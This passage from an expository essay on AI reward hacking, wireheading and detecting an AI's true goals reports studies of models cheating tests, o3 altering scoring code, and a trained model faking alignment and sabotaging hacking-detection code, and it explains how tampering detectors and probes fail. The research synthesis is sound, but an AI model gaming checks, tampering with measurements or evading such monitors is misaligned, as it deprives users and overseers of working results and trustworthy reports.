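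Çağatan and Zhao checked how much the missing instructions mattered in a third game, a boat race in which the agent can earn reward by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. So ambiguity explained part of the failure in that game, and perhaps in the tomato game too.

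They also trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning on four of the games, but not the tomato game. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth, and ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The untrained versions had done badly on both measures, with no such gap, so in this game at least, optimising the reward created the failure. In another game, encouraging the models to explore only delayed the unsafe strategy. The boat produces the indicator (crossing a tile in the right direction) without the value (completing laps), but it doesn't tamper with anything.

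METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a later incident in which more capable agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked another company. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

This would make sense for agents that wanted a high score or a high reward, but also for agents that wanted to do the task properly and were unsure what counted as success. A conscientious student may ask to see the marking scheme for the same reason. Knowing how a scorer works makes it easier to tamper with, but an agent can want that knowledge without wanting to tamper. The finding suggests that scoring mattered to the agents, but it doesn't show which row of the table they belong in.

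### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard's suggested method for avoiding the delusion box became part of the design that replaced his 2001 proposal. He started from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he could not hear them. He judged that they were reasonably happy from his mental model of the situation, not from seeing them. A person who cares about their dogs in this way gains nothing from watching a convincing film of happy dogs, because the person knows it is a film.

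Hibbard's agent works out its utility in two stages. It first uses its history h of actions and observations to infer a model q of the world. It then assigns utilities to the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given what the agent has done and seen, and the sum covers all such histories. Suppose a shop robot gets a utility of 1 when a customer is happy and 0 otherwise. If it is 90% sure the customer is happy, its utility is 0.9. Covering its camera with a picture of a happy customer won't raise its utility, because the robot knows it put the picture there, so the picture is no evidence about the customer.

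He proved that the agent declines the box in a toy world with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by matching the third, which is hidden. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can dictate what it sees, which amounts to a delusion box, but doing so would make it lose track of the pattern. After 50 steps without looking, there is only about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that the pattern has continued undisturbed, so the agent keeps observing the actual variables.

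Hibbard's agent keeps observing its environment because it needs the information, and this reason can disappear. He notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. He also acknowledges that he has shown his result only in examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

Another difficulty is that the designers have to write down the goal before the agent has learned its model, so their description must match something in a model nobody has seen yet. Hibbard's example is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must find John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep searching.

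The model also has to be accurate. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers accuracy a more basic requirement than avoiding wireheading. He points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### When the sensor is part of the world

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, simplify Hibbard's argument and then show how it can fail. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, which includes things like the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, and a delusion, which describes how the agent's sensors distort the reward it receives. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the delusion doesn't affect utility, so the agent has no incentive to change its sensors.

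But the sensors are also part of the world, and a utility function can refer to them. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter give the counterexample

u(s) = d(u′(s)),

where u′(s) is the reward before any distortion. This is a function of the state of the world, but its value is whatever reward the sensors would report. It is highest when the sensors turn every reward into the maximum, so an agent with this utility function would wirehead even if its model of the world were perfect. In the shop, "the camera's output reads 'smile'" is just as much a fact about the world as "the customer is smiling".

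Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from the inner-state functions in their theorem. They reply that a similar argument against wireheading seems to work for both. Their counterexample doesn't contradict his proof about the toy world, where the goal refers to a hidden variable rather than a sensor. But it means that defining utility over the world isn't enough to prevent wireheading, because the definition must also refer to the right part of the world.

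An agent that learns its utility function from rewards can't use those rewards to rule out a function like the one in the counterexample, because that function fits them whether or not the sensors distort them. Even conflict cases can't resolve this ambiguity, because no reward can be evidence against the hypothesis that the goal is the reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might consider such functions so unlikely from the start that they do no harm.

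Such an agent may also tamper with its own evidence. In their example, a chess-playing agent is unsure what its designers want. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should avoid it. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of +1, it will conclude that losing was good all along and value the result at 1. It has made itself believe in a goal that is easier to satisfy, instead of achieving the one it thought most likely.

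To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take only actions after which the rewards it expects to see match those implied by its beliefs about the goal. If the agent rigs the sensor, it expects a reward of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the goal imply only a one-third probability of +1, so the action is forbidden. In a small simulation, an agent that maximised reward always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while the restricted agent usually had only undistorted states to choose from. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that how to give a realistic agent two sets of beliefs that match when its sensors are working properly is still an open problem.

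### Which part of the world?

Even if all of this works and an agent has no incentive to distort what it sees, its goal could still be about smiles in the world instead of happiness. Hibbard expects designers to specify goals with descriptions, images and sounds, which the agent will match to its model. A collection of pictures of happy people might match either "this person is happy" or "this person is smiling". An agent that settled on smiling would never cover its camera, because it would need an accurate view of every face, but it would still have a reason to freeze those faces into smiles.

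Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent has the same limitation. They assume the reward equals the true utility until something distorts it. If the person giving the rewards judges customers by their smiles, this assumption is false from the start. Protecting the reward from distortion then ensures that the agent learns about smiles.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat badly chosen rewards, faulty sensors and wireheading as a single problem, in which the observed reward differs from the true one in some states. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward. It might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be false too. Everitt and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how rewards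 can be corrupted, even the best agent's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half the worst agent's.

They recommend letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for example from stories or from a supervisor's careful evaluation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower's reward only when it is in the shower, so it has no way to discover that the reading is false. A second source of information can reveal the error, and this could help with indicators as well as with sensors. A supervisor who knows the customers might tell the robot that the frozen smiles are not happy ones. But if the supervisor sees only photographs of the faces, they will make the same mistake as the robot.

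Everitt and Hutter compare the two kinds of agent to people deciding whether to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives anyone inside the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent that wants reward would enter, and one with a goal about the world would refuse. But if the second agent's goal was for people to smile or have pleasant experiences, it could refuse to enter and still have a reason to put people inside.

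## Does understanding the value stop an AI from pursuing the indicator?

If an AI froze people's faces into smiles only because it didn't understand happiness, the problem would shrink as AI systems became more intelligent, because a more capable system would notice the mistake and stop. Hibbard gave roughly this answer about smiley faces, and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore later turned it into a general argument.

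### The case that it does

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore considers a machine that sets out to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. To do this despite resistance, the machine would have to outwit all of humanity while believing that benevolence could mean doing something violent to people against their will. Loosemore doubts that one mind could do both. Most listeners would think a person who proposed the plan was insane, and he sees no reason to call a machine intelligent if it proposes the same thing.

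Loosemore's main argument starts from the premise that a capable machine will know its reasoning can go wrong, because it will know that its concepts are imprecise, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. If its own programmers then tell it that the drip is the result of a design error, it has overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case. If it carries on anyway, it is treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. He adds that such a machine would have ignored evidence in this way throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

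Programmers could also make the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had considered this safeguard and objected that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them before rewiring them. That is a good question about a machine that must ask permission before it acts, but Yudkowsky was describing a machine that treats the programmers' satisfaction as one more indicator to raise.

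### Knowing without being moved

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had already given the standard reply in 2013, which he summed up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A machine can understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it.

Suppose a shop robot can get 10 smiles by serving its customers, or force 100 by stimulating their faces. It is 99% sure that nobody wants the forced smiles. If its goal is smiles, what people want matters to it only if they might interfere. Otherwise it forces the smiles, because 100 is more than 10. Now suppose the robot is unsure what its goal is and treats people's objections as evidence about it. It thinks there is a 99% chance that a forced smile is worth −1 and a 1% chance that it is worth +1. Forcing 100 smiles then has an expected value of −98,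 so it serves the customers instead.

The two robots understand people equally well. Loosemore's argument works for the second, which can be mistaken about its own goal. Forcing smiles is not an error by the first robot's standard, so knowing that it makes errors gives that robot no reason to stop.

His argument about the machine's development has the same weakness. Training can correct a machine's false beliefs about chemistry or psychology because they cause it to fail at things, but a wrong goal doesn't have to cause any such failure. A robot that wants smiles has as much reason as any other to learn what upsets people, so it could be sensible about everything else. Human beings are a partial example. A MIRI research agenda from 2017 points out that people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction do not conclude that contraception is wrong.

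Programmers might instead tell the machine to adopt the right goal as soon as it is intelligent enough to understand what that is. Bensinger answers that they have to write this instruction at the start, in terms the early machine can follow. They would have to list features that seem to them good signs of the right goal, so the machine's goal would again be an indicator.

The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more careful version of the optimistic case in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He agrees that nobody can program a complex goal in full, and concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any such standard looks like a further goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. People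 seem to reason this way when they work out what they really want. A machine with the vague goal of making people happy would draw on what it knew about people to decide whether a forced smile counts.

This is plausible if the goal is vague. The machine has much less to work out if training has already given it a precise standard for smiles. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen still thinks coherence will be enough when combined with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would hold. But this helps only if the machine's reasoning can revise its goal, and intelligence doesn't ensure that.

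### What language models changed

For years, both sides argued about hypothetical AI systems. Then language models arrived that could discuss happiness sensibly, and Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should change their minds. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when their literal words suggested something else.

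Matthew Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, identifying them, and caring about them. A machine that understands them might still lie about them or keep silent. To identify them, it must give people a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to doing this. Because MIRI had expected it to be hard, he concluded that alignment was probably easier than MIRI had believed. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he has granted elsewhere that it might conceivably understand morality without caring about it.

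Much of the argument that followed was about what the early critics had said. One disputed text is Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The device blows up the building, and the explosion hurls her body into the air. Distance from the fire was an indicator of rescue, and the device maximised it.

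Barnett took the story to mean that it is hard to write down all the judgements a person would make about a rescue. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note denying that he had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the story is about how complex those values are, which matters because all of that complexity has to get into the AI's goals.

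The note is a fair answer to people who thought he had predicted stupid machines, but Barnett had written that MIRI never held that view. Barnett's claim was about identification, and the record gives him some support on that narrower question. Yudkowsky's essay on the dispute with Hibbard described the real problem as communicating the boundary of a category such as "good". In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. Barnett later admitted that his careless wording had invited misreading.

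If Barnett is right about the history, developers have a useful new tool, since a language model would judge happiness far better than Hibbard's recogniser. They still have to get another system to pursue what the model judges to be good. If they use the model's judgments as a reward, those judgments become another indicator of happiness.

Better understanding also makes rival goals easier to learn. Suppose that, given what a weak model already knows, it takes 40 more bits to specify happiness as the goal and 30 to specify smiles. For a stronger model, the figures might be 15 and 5. Both goals are now much simpler to specify, but the gap is still 10 bits. If each extra bit halves the chance that a model learns a goal, both models would favour smiles by about 1,000 to 1. Better understanding helps with this problem only if it narrows the gap, and we can't tell whether it has from GPT-4's good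 answers about ethics.

A year after his essay, Barnett restated his point as a testable claim about behaviour. The old thought experiments were about machines that followed a flawed goal to its literal extreme, but he wrote that current language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

### Three conditions

An AI that forces someone to smile might confuse smiles with happiness. It might know the difference and pursue smiles anyway. Or it might pursue happiness but sometimes slip and pursue smiles instead, just as people who value their health sometimes eat cake.

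| Condition | Does it recognise that a forced smile isn't happiness? | What happens when someone points this out | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses the two | No | It may go either way | Information about conflict cases |
| Knows the difference, pursues smiles | Yes | It carries on, or hides what it is doing | A different goal |
| Pursues happiness, sometimes slips | Yes, at least on reflection | It tries to put things right | Checks, practice, more time to think |

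Understanding the value takes an AI out of the condition in the first row, but doesn't determine which of the other conditions it ends up in. A robot that has only seen customers' happiness and smiles together may have a single category for both. Once it learns that one can occur without the other, its goal might be either happiness or smiles. Loosemore expects it to be happiness. Bensinger's reply implies that learning the difference doesn't determine which, and further training on smiles would favour smiles.

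Some behaviour fits none of the rows. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, even though they presumably knew that most questions have nothing to do with them. This could have been a habit rather than the result of a goal about goblins.

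### Coding models trained on flawed tests

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how understanding and reward hacking develop together. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, on about 3,200 programming problems and rewarded it according to the share of tests its program passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The model saw only the problem and wasn't told about the loopholes. The researchers checked whether the programs worked using a complete set of tests that didn't affect the reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

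The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around training step 100, then fell to 0.12, while the share of programs that were hacks rose to about 0.65.

Beigi and colleagues tested what the model understood by showing it the same set of programs at each stage of training, so any change in the answers came from the model. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass limited tests, and how it might pass them without solving the problem. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

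The model began to give clear verdicts on correctness around step 27 and clear predictions about the tests around step 47. Around step 103, it began to explain clearly how a program could exploit the tests. It did not begin hacking frequently until about step 164.

The early verdicts were clear but often wrong. On faulty programs that the flawed tests accept, the model's reasoning changed as follows.

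| Step of training | Called the faulty program correct | Acknowledged that it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 11% |
| 80 | 53% | 34% |
| 200 | 14% | 74% |

The remaining answers were uncertain. Hacking increased as the model learned to recognise faulty programs, though it should have declined if confusion were the only cause. In one example from the paper, the model first presented a trick as a real solution, later expressed doubt about it, and finally submitted it after noting that it didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. The model no longer fit the first row of the table, and its reward had come from the tests throughout.

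The percentages describe how the model judged a fixed set of programs, so they don't mean that it recognized 74% of its own hacks as faulty. Even so, they make ignorance a poor explanation for the hacking late in training.

Beigi and colleagues also combined the three abilities into one score, the share of faulty programs on which the model showed all three strongly. This score predicted hacking before it was visible. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores reached a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, while versions that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

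### What happened when the reward changed

At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 0.40 and the combined score was 0.74, the researchers copied the model and trained each copy with a different reward. They didn't tell the copies that anything had changed.

| Reward after the switch | Hacking rate afterwards | Combined score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same flawed tests | Rose towards 0.65 | 0.78 |
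| The complete tests | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.04–0.07 | About 0.15 |

The accurate reward cut the hacking rate to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but it left the model's knowledge of the loopholes almost intact. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to appear the first time. In other copies of the model, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Hacking moved to the open one, which then accounted for 85–91% of all hacks.

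A simpler explanation than a hidden goal is that the model remembered a trick that had worked and started using it again when it was rewarded. A locksmith who knows how to break into houses still knows how after years of honest work, and that doesn't mean he wants to burgle. An accurate reward doesn't push the model to lose this knowledge, because predicting what tests will accept also helps it write programs that pass them honestly. Random rewards did erode the knowledge, but they are useless for training.

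A comparison between models also suggests that a model with more of the capability doesn't always use it more. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B had the highest combined score in its group, 0.82, but its hacking rate of 0.48 was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models. Beigi and colleagues think its safety training may partly suppress hacking.

The abilities seem to contribute to the hacking. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity corresponding to all three, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, and the model's coding accuracy in ordinary conditions hardly changed (0.61 before, 0.59 after). However, the change also led to fewer honest but incomplete solutions and more ordinary failures.

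The study covers only programming, with loopholes that the researchers chose. It relies on two model judges for its measurements, although people who checked 600 of the labels agreed with 92% of them. The combined score measures whether a model can recognise and explain a gap between the tests and the task, not whether it is inclined to exploit that gap. A model with a value concept might score just as highly and use its knowledge to warn the developers that their tests were broken.

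### Shortcuts that models knew were unwanted

Similar behaviour appears in commercial models that nobody had deliberately trained on faulty tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models, mainly OpenAI's o3, that tried to raise their scores by altering the scoring code or finding an existing answer instead of solving the problem. This happened in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program there. On one of those research tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run.

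METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so the first two rows of the table of conditions may both describe it, depending on the task. Older cases of reward hacking were easier to explain as ignorance. For example, an agent trained only to play a boat-racing game learns nothing about what people intend by a race.

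The model gave these answers after it had produced its plan, and a model might recognise a problem only when someone asks about it. METR therefore arranged for OpenAI to search o3's private reasoning on 2,752 earlier queries. In the flagged cases that METR reviewed, the model had reasoned about the shortcut much as it did in its visible output. This makes it unlikely that the model took the shortcut by accident, though a model can plan a shortcut without considering whether anyone would object.

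Telling o3 what people wanted made little difference. On a task where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, METR added a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rate was then 95%, according to the table that MIRI reproduces. Each version was run only 20 times, so the rise from 16 runs to 19 may well be chance. But if the model had merely misunderstood the task, one would expect a large fall, and there is no sign of one. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

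METR concludes that the models understand what users want but seem misaligned with users' goals. It also suggests that the model may see the test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. o3 could probably tell that the "real consequences" were contrived. People tried the same tasks with money at stake, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did.

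This is a problem for Barnett's later claim but doesn't refute it. He said that language models *usually* do what users mean, and a rate of 0.7% on ordinary tasks is consistent with that. The exceptions are concentrated in tasks where a program scores the work and the model can see how. METR thinks these are also the tasks where conditions most resemble reinforcement learning.

### When the shortcut is allowed

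Understanding can also affect what a model learns from taking a shortcut. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked.

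The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people, and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

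The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on almost every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward and the shortcuts were the same, so the difference must come from how the instruction changed what the shortcuts meant. A likely explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad conduct. A model rewarded for doing what it knows is forbidden may learn to be the sort of character that does forbidden things, whereas a model with permission is only following instructions.

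Beigi and colleagues found that as their model's combined score rose during training, so did its rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. The score accounted for 77% of the variation in that rate between versions of the model. The score rose about 45 steps before the rate did, but this is still a correlation between two things that both increased with training.

Permission to cheat protects the rest of the model's behaviour but doesn't improve its work on the task, since programs that cheat their tests still don't work. The timing of the instruction may also matter. Anthropic's researchers gave theirs during training, while the model was learning what kind of act cheating was. METR instructed o3 after it had learned to take shortcuts, which may be why the instructions changed so little.

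## How can one tell which goal an AI has?

Researchers can ask an AI about its goal, watch what it does when a value and its measurable signs call for different actions, or examine the activity inside its network. All of these methods rely on signs of the goal, so they can mislead, much as a smile can mislead about happiness or a blood test about health. For example, o3 told METR that its plan to cheat went against the user's intention, but that answer didn't reveal o3's goal.

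### Asking the AI

Suppose a shop robot tells its developers that it wants people to be happy. A robot with an indicator concept could be sincere, because it may use "happy" to mean the outcomes it pursues. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag this statement, and real detectors are far from perfect. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, detectors built for language models failed to generalise from some types of lie to others in Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark.

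Questions about conflict cases are more useful. The developers might ask whether a smile counts as happiness when the person's face is paralysed. A robot that answers yes probably has an indicator concept. But a robot built on a language model can answer no whatever goal it pursues, because it has learned how English speakers use the word "happy". The coding model in the previous section, for example, learned to call faulty programs faulty while it submitted more of them.

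Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of AIs with a value concept would answer no, and that 90% of AIs with an indicator concept would too. A developer who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 91% confident of an indicator concept after hearing yes, but only 52% confident of a value concept after hearing no. The question is easy to ask and worth asking, but a no is very weak evidence that the AI has a value concept.

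"Would you freeze a customer's face to get a smile?" is a better question because it is about what the robot would do, not what a word means. The robot may be unable to predict what it would do, though. Its developers have probably also trained it on similar questions, and if the raters approved of "no", training made that answer more likely whether or not it was true.

Anthropic's *AuditBench* tests how well investigators can find hidden behaviours in language models. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours and not to admit it, so investigators can't rely on asking. Because the researchers trained in the behaviours themselves, they can check whether an investigator has found the right one. AI agents acting as investigators sometimes used their tools too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or found good evidence but didn't reach the right conclusion.

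### The truth, or what a person would conclude

Asking would work much better if developers could train a model to answer truthfully. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is hard. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but doesn't report. The report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, the AI presumably keeps track of what happens to the diamond. Its developers add a second component, called the reporter, that reads the AI's internal activity and answers "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer.

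One possible reporter translates what the AI knows into English. Another works out what a person looking at the camera image would conclude and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | The developers' label | Reporter that translates | Reporter that simulates a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
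| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | Yes, by mistake | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only the first two situations, both reporters answer everything correctly, and the choice between them depends on the network's inductive bias. If the data also includes the third situation with the mistaken label, training penalises the truthful reporter. A reporter that simulates a person has an indicator concept of truth, so both causes of indicator goals, ambiguity and label error, also affect attempts to detect such goals.

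The developers could stage some thefts with photographs and label them correctly. This would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive person, but not one that simulates a person who knows about photographs. But people can stage only the tricks they have thought of, and the worry is about tricks that nobody would notice. The 2021 report looks for a method that would work even in the worst case, and doesn't estimate how often training would produce a reporter that simulates a person.

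Asking a language model questions in plain English may not produce true answers. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, expect prompting to fail in the hardest cases, where the model understands more than people do. Nobody in the text it learned from answered a question like "Is there a diamond?" using superhuman understanding, so the model is likely to give the answer people would believe.

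The Alignment Research Center later proposed a way to avoid the question. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason why a model predicts pictures of a diamond, using data that contains no tampering, and then checking whether that reason still applies to each new case. In the shop, the robot normally predicts a smile because it has pleased the customer. If it predicts a smile because it is about to stimulate the customer's face, the normal explanation no longer fits, and the developers get a warning without having to ask the robot what happiness is. But unusual reasons can also be harmless, such as a customer seeing a puppy outside, and the post presents the strategy as a vague hope with much of the detail still to work out.

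### Diamonds in a Python list

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research ran an experiment on part of this problem to find out whether a model that can predict measurements also contains enough information to reveal when someone has tampered with them.

The data has two parts. In the *trusted* set, people understand every case well enough to be sure that the measurements are right. The *untrusted* set is wider and harder, and some of its measurements are wrong, but the developers don't know which. When all the measurements in a case are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the good outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without any true labels from the untrusted set.

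In the simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the list starts with an object called "Diamond". Two pieces of code, a protector and a robber, then change the list. At the end the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should contain the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code that computes the other two measurements. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements still come out positive.

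The researchers generated these programs from 105 hand-written templates. The trusted set used only the 29 templates that could not lead to tampering, and had 5,000 examples, half of them positive. Of the 20,000 untrusted examples, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% were negative on every measurement, and 15% had measurements that disagreed.

The other three datasets apply the same structure to text and to ordinary programming.

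| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, description | Programs from the 29 easy templates |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | Stories in very simple English |
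| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | Three features that a rewritten text should have if it does | Texts with a limited set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Test cases | Programs of four lines or fewer |

For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the supposed truth, because testing the plans in reality would have cost too much.

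### How the detectors work

Each detector starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. Most then add a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

The most successful technique is to look for evidence of tampering. When the measurements disagree, something has probably gone wrong. For example, one camera might show a diamond while another shows an empty stand. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, and hoped it would also detect successful tampering, where the measurements agree but are all false. This relies on the model having similar internal representations of failed and successful tampering.

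A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third technique takes the model's activity, removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, and trains a probe on what remains, using the trusted set. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model but leaves out the overall verdict on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, since those may be fakes.

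The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the diamond data, with a small model of 350 million parameters, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the researchers doubt their explanation of why exclusion fine-tuning works.

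It is less clear how close these scores come to the best possible. Roger and colleagues compare their detectors with a probe trained on the true labels. They write in one place that no technique comes close to this probe on the diamond data, and in another that four techniques do. In their post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they write that overall, no technique comes close to predicting the truth as reliably as training on true labels does.

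In practice, 0.93 is useful but means losing many real positives. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removes 95% of the fakes will also remove about a third of the real positives. The untrusted diamond data has one fake for every four real positives. Out of 100 positives, a developer would keep about 54 real ones and one fake, so the share of fakes would fall from 20% to about 2%.

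A developer can also choose such a threshold without knowing the true labels. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. They let through 3.8% with the probe for evidence of tampering and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe.

### Where the detectors failed

The results on the other datasets were worse. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. On text properties, the same probe clearly beat the simplest methods but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, which most resembles a problem developers already have, no technique beat the simplest methods. One reason may be that an honest mistake often makes a program pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between the tests isn't a sign of tampering.

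In one variant of the stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor's measurements would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe did badly on these stories. Roger and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence, instead of whether tampering had occurred. The probe had apparently formed an indicator concept of tampering, which would miss any tampering that left no evidence. Training a whole model instead of a probe worked much better in this variant, with scores of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

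It is unclear how much the method would help with happiness. Suppose the shop robot's developers measure customers' happiness with a camera, a microphone and a questionnaire sent the next day. If the robot clumsily freezes a customer's face, the camera records a smile while the microphone picks up distress. A probe trained on such mismatches might also recognise cases where the robot has manipulated all three measurements. But if the robot gives customers a pleasant drug, all three may work properly and give positive readings, so there is little tampering to find. The method also needs a trusted set of examples in which people know who is happy, which is harder to check than whether a Python list contains a diamond.

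Progress since 2023 has been modest. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the same team argues that work on detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than work on the general problem of training strong models on weak supervision. But a reviewer commenting under the team's original post was disappointed that the paper had only two citations. The reviewer also doubted that developers can build enough reliable measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI to do.

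### Watching what the AI does

A well-chosen case in which a value conflicts with its measurable signs can reveal an AI's goal, even without access to the model's internals. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose instructions and tests no program can satisfy together (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers while a test requires that 2 and 2 make 5. A program that follows the instructions must fail that test, so a pass means that the model put the test ahead of the instructions.

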